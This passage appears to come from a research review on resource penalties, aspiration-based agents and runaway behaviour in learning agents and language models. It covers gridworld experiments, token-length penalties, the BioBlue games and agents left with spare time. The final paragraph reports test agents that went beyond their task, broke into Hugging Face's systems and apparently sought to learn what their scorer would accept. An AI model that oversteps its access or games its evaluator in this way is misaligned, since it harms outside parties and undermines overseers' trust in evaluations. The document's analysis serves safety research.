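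A large enough penalty for each press fixed the problem. On the simplified grid with slowly growing needs, an ideal agent would stop pressing at any penalty above 0.0114. With a penalty just below that, 0.01, the trained agents learned the task in only 3 of 20 training runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in every run. Here too, the reason may be how the agent behaves before it has learned anything. Acting at random, it presses about 91 times in a full run, which takes 0.91 from its score at the lower penalty and 9.1 at the higher one. A designer who sets the penalty by working out what an ideal agent would do may therefore set it too low for an agent that is still learning.

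Metoyer also found agents that repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. While an agent relieved one need, the other two grew to their maximum, so the total relief approached $0.75 - 2 = -1.25$. These agents averaged −0.936, again with later rewards counting slightly less, and every layout had a route to the goal that scored better. Training had settled on a poor habit, although someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the reward encouraged endless collecting.

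The tests cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The predictions came before the experiments, but Metoyer made the main calculations about ideal behaviour afterwards. The experiments did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, and Metoyer reports all 9. The difference between results with and without the button is too large to be due to chance. But a run ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so these experiments can't show what an agent would do with spare time after succeeding.

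### Learning to aim for a target

Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum have had less testing. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) applied the idea to Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total score each action will lead to and corrects the estimates with experience. SatisfIA has since concentrated on planning. Its researchers assume for now that the agent already has a good model of the world, so that they can settle the decision rule before dealing with the problems that learning adds.

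They also have a principled reason. One of the project's working hypotheses is that designers must write the rule for choosing actions themselves rather than let it emerge from training, because only then can anyone know its properties in advance. The hypothesis allows an agent to learn how the world works, but it rules out agents built from a single large neural network, including most language-model agents. The closest existing design the researchers know of is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded behaviour to produce actions that fit a requested total reward. A designer can request a moderate total, but the network is not guaranteed to achieve it.

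Learning makes a target harder to hit because the agent's estimates are wrong at first. Suppose the target is 5 and the agent believes that one action leads to a total of 0 and another to 10, so it chooses each half the time. If the second action really leads to 20, the agent averages 10, twice its target. Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of the best action. If the agent believes that the second action leads to 20 when it really leads to 10, the agent chooses that action only a quarter of the time and averages 2.5. A maximiser with the same mistaken estimates would still have picked the better action both times, because it only needs to rank the actions correctly, while an agent that aims for a target needs accurate estimates of their totals.

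The formal model also leaves out the behaviour that resource penalties are meant to prevent, because the agent becomes inactive when it reaches a final state and stays inactive until someone gives it a new task. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems. Runs in Metoyer's grids and in the gridworlds used to test impact penalties end in a similar way, so in all of these the experimenter decides when the agent stops.

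### Penalties on long answers

The nearest relative of a resource penalty in everyday use is the length penalty that developers add when they train reasoning models. In its simplest form, the trainer scores each response by

$$R = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \lambda L$$

where $\mathbb{I}(\text{correct})$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. This is the formula $U - \lambda R$ with tokens as the resource.

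If $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.98. Using another 1,500 tokens to check it lowers the score by 0.015, so training favours the check only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.5 percentage points.

With their penalty on tokens after the answer, Chang and colleagues cut much of this checking without lowering average accuracy in their tests.

The main failure is stopping too early, and the formula predicts where it will happen. For example, if a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time by writing 12,000 tokens, the full attempt scores $0.1 - 0.12 = -0.02$ on average. A short guess scores about 0, so training favours the guess. If the model solves an easier problem 95% of the time in 2,000 tokens, the same penalty per token leaves an average score of 0.93, and the model keeps working. In general, an attempt is worth making only if its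 chance of success exceeds $\lambda L$, which rules out long attempts on hard problems first. Lee and colleagues' mixed results with a bonus for short answers only partly fit this pattern.

A trained model differs from an agent that maximises $U - \lambda R$ because the penalty for using tokens applies only during training. Once people are using the model, it writes whatever training has made likely.

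The model learns a habit that raised its average reward across the training problems, which may not suit the problem it is working on. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a 1,500-token check halves the chance of an error. On hard problems the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a check adds 0.05 to the expected reward. On easy ones the chance is 1%, and a check adds 0.005. If the penalty for the extra tokens is 0.015, the model should check only the hard problems. But if it can't tell them apart, and half the training problems are hard, a check adds 0.0275 on average and the model learns to check everything. If only one problem in ten is hard, a check adds 0.0095 on average and the model learns to check nothing, including the hard problems where a check would be worth the penalty.

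A model trained with a length penalty also doesn't respond to the stakes as a maximiser would. The agent in the halving example raised its checks from nine to 29 when the goal became a million times as valuable. The model has no penalty weight to compare with the new goal's value, so it will check more only if its training or instructions lead it to write more when a task is important. This eases the worry about endless checking, since a very valuable goal doesn't cancel the restraint, but it also means the model may check too little when a user's problem is important.

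Tokens are also a narrow measure of resource use. A model that answers a maths question uses almost nothing else, but an agent with access to a computer can start an overnight test with one short command. A penalty on tokens would make that command more attractive than an hour of careful reading. A model also stops when its response ends and waits for the next prompt, while an agent that runs in a loop can keep prompting itself.

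### Language models asked to keep a balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect limits explained to them. It used two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple games, with ten trials per game and 100 steps per trial. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history of its actions and rewards, and the current state, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

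In the simplest game, the model has to keep a quantity $H$ near a target $H^*$. At each step it chooses an amount $a_t$ to add, and chance adds or removes a little more:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number between −5 and 3. It lowers $H$ by 1 on average, so the model needs to add about 1 per step. The model earns 1 for every unit it adds, but if $H$ is more than 10 away from the target, it loses 10 for every unit of the difference. At 11 above the target, it loses 110 at every step, which is more than it could earn by adding any sensible amount.

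The second game has two such quantities, which don't affect each other. In the third, the model harvests a resource that grows back to a maximum of 20 units, and does so faster when more is left. In the fourth, the model splits at most ten units per step between two stocks. Each further unit in a stock is worth less than the last, and the model loses points if the stocks become unequal.

| Game | A good policy | What the models did |
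|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a target | Add about one unit per step | Largely succeeded |
| Two quantities with targets | Add about one unit per step to each | Drove one far above its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
| A resource that grows back | Harvest about five units per step | One model took too little and the other too much |
| Two stocks with diminishing returns | Keep the stocks equal | Often put everything into one stock |

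The models' behaviour in the fourth game scored badly on the feedback they were given. The stocks start at 110 and 120. A model that put all 1,000 units into the first stock over 100 steps would earn about 232 points from harvesting, while one that kept the stocks level would earn about 337. The penalty for inequality matters far more. At the last step, the unbalanced model would gain less than 1 point from its harvest and lose 494 for the difference between the stocks. The models received the harvest reward and the inequality penalty separately at every step.

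In the third game, by contrast, a model that harvested all 20 units at once would get only one unit per step afterwards, for a total of 119 over the trial. Taking five units per step would yield 500. One model harvested enough to slow the regrowth but never used up the resource.

Across the games, the models often played sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong, even though the history was still far from filling their context windows. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes the same experiments and adds that some trials went well to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they went wrong. One model increased a quantity by a larger amount at each step.

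It is less clear how often this happened. The researchers describe the failures as frequent, but they found them by reading the records of individual trials, not with an automatic test. Reading the records made sense because averages can hide these failures. One trial might go wrong at step 30 and another at step 70, and a model might favour the first stock in one trial and the second in another, so an average over trials would make the two stocks look balanced. But a judgement based on reading ten records per game is difficult to compare with results for other models.

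The failure to recover is also partly due to the games, because in those with targets the model can add to a quantity but can't remove anything. If it drives a quantity to 60 above the target and then stops adding, random changes will take about 50 steps to bring the quantity back to within 10 of the target. A model that corrected its mistake at step 60 would therefore still be losing points at step 100. A model that keeps adding is still at fault, but a poor score late in a trial is weaker evidence of a failure to recover than the model's choices are.

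### Maximising or copying

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to runaway optimisers, agents that push one quantity as far as it will go. The comparison describes the behaviour well but doesn't easily explain it, because the behaviour didn't earn the models more reward. The researchers designed the games so that the actions people would want also earned the most reward, and they note that the failures therefore aren't true cases of gaming a badly written goal. An expected utility maximiser given those rewards would have kept the stocks level.

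The models might have been maximising something else, such as the size of one stock, or they might have been repeating their own earlier answers. A language model continues text, and after 40 steps that text is mostly its own answers. If it has happened to give the first stock more than the second a few times in a row, the most likely next answer may be to do so again, regardless of the rewards. The later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this second explanation, suggesting that models increasingly base their actions on the pattern of recent ones and less on the original instructions.

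Some of the results fit copying better than maximising. The models sometimes swung repeatedly between high and low numbers, which served no purpose in the game and which an agent trying to enlarge a stock would have no reason to do. In the game with diminishing returns, an explicit hint to balance the stocks improved the model's play considerably, though it still occasionally went wrong after a good start. The growing additions are harder to explain as copying, because a model that only repeated its last number would not increase it. However, a model can also continue a rising sequence.

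Copying doesn't fully explain the problem, because a model playing with a single quantity has just as much of its own history to copy, yet the problem appears only when there are several goals. The same abstract leaves the reason open. Perhaps a single target gives the model an easy rule to repeat, which is to add a little when the number is low, so copying does no harm. With two quantities, the model has to notice which one needs attention at each step.

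The researchers also suggest that long repetitive work may push a model into a state resembling human stress or boredom, and that models may fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. Neither suggestion has been tested in these games. They also point to *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models run a simulated vending machine for very long periods. Every model failed in some runs, and the failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up. But those models mostly forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in irrelevant loops. Long tasks evidently cause several kinds of failure, only some of which resemble maximising.

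Whether an agent is copying its past actions or maximising something greatly affects when it stops. A model that copies itself may keep ordering steel because it ordered steel the last five times. It has no plan that depends on the steel, so it has no reason to hide its orders or to resist when someone cancels them. Clearing its history might be enough to stop it, whereas a maximiser with a use for the steel would still order more.

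*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, June 2025) proposes ways to find out which of these is happening, but reports no results. Pihlakas would first replace reading records by hand with a "Runaway Index", an automatic score for how often and how early a model loses its balance, breaks a limit or begins to repeat itself. A program would flag a trial when the model has pursued a single goal against the instructions for more than a set number of consecutive steps, and Pihlakas would compare the flags with human judgements.

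The most informative test in the plan is to hide the history from the model and show it only the latest numbers. This removes nothing useful, because in these games the current state contains everything the model needs to choose well. If the model then plays well, its earlier answers were probably causing its mistakes. If one stock is far too large and the model still adds to it, something other than copying its earlier answers must be the cause. Pihlakas also wants to remove past steps one at a time to see which ones trigger the runaway behaviour, and to insert a stretch of that behaviour into the record of a model that has been playing well.

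The plan also includes remedies, such as reminding the model of its limits from time to time and returning it to an earlier point in the record when it goes wrong. Pihlakas would also test whether a model that notices its own failure is willing to erase its recent memory to recover. Prompts usually describe actions in positive terms and inaction as nothing at all, so Pihlakas suggests giving inaction a positive label. In one planned version of the games, outside events would sometimes push a quantity out of range whatever the model did, and the best response would be to wait.

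The same test would work on an agent that has finished its task. If the agent stops when the prompt lists "leave the finished work alone" as an acceptable option, but continues when every listed option is more work, its persistence is due more to the prompt than to any desire for certainty.

### Agents with time to spare

The halving example implies that a maximiser will keep checking after it finishes its job if it still has free resources. Language-model agents with free time also tend to find something to do, though not always checking. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), seven agents treated their freedom as a project to manage, a pattern the study calls "systematic production". Three of them used OpenAI's GPT-5, three used its earlier reasoning model o3, and one used xAI's Grok.

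One of the o3 agents invented an algorithm inspired by ants' scent trails, in which a negative scent marks paths to avoid. It wrote the algorithm out in detail and linked it to an idea from reinforcement learning. By its tenth cycle of activity, it was looking for errors in its design, although it had no one to deliver the design to. To do this, it imagined a run of the program and predicted that the new method would fail much less often than an existing one.

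This resembles over-verification because the agent spent its spare time testing something it had already made, but it wasn't making sure of a goal that someone had set. The test was also a poor one, because working through a program in thought can expose a mistake in its logic but can't measure how often the program fails. An agent that wanted to be certain would have preferred a real trial if it could run one. The behaviour looks more like a habit of producing work, which training on tasks would be expected to teach. An agent like this will fill whatever time it has, so switching it off at the end of a job is a better remedy than penalising its checks.

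*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of agents already in use outside experiments. Foster traces this to how computers manage programs. An operating system can limit a program's memory or time, and can end it, but it has no information about what the program is for or whether more work would be worthwhile. It therefore ends programs without regard to the value of letting them continue. This rarely matters for ordinary programs, because a programmer has already decided what they will do, but an agent that plans as it goes needs a budget tied to the value of its goal.

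Foster's distinction between limits and budgets is close to the one between a deadline and a penalty weight. A limit stops a runaway agent whatever the cause. A budget works only if the agent takes it into account, and an agent stuck in a loop because it has misread an error message may not.

It is therefore hard to tell from a large bill why an agent kept running. An agent that repeats a failed command all night may use as much electricity as one that runs a thousand different tests on finished work, but the two would respond differently to a change in circumstances. An agent that is testing to check its work should stop when further tests can no longer affect the result, and should run fewer tests when each one is penalised. If neither change affects its behaviour, it probably isn't weighing the value of another test.

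In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went much further than anyone had asked and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their scorer worked. Like an agent that over-verifies, they went to great lengths for information about whether they would succeed. But an agent that over-verifies has done its task and wants to know whether the result is real, while these agents wanted to know what the scorer would accept. That information is useful to an agent whose success depends on approval, whether or not its work is good. A penalty that began when the task was complete might not have applied to these agents, since an agent can study its scorer before it has finished anything.
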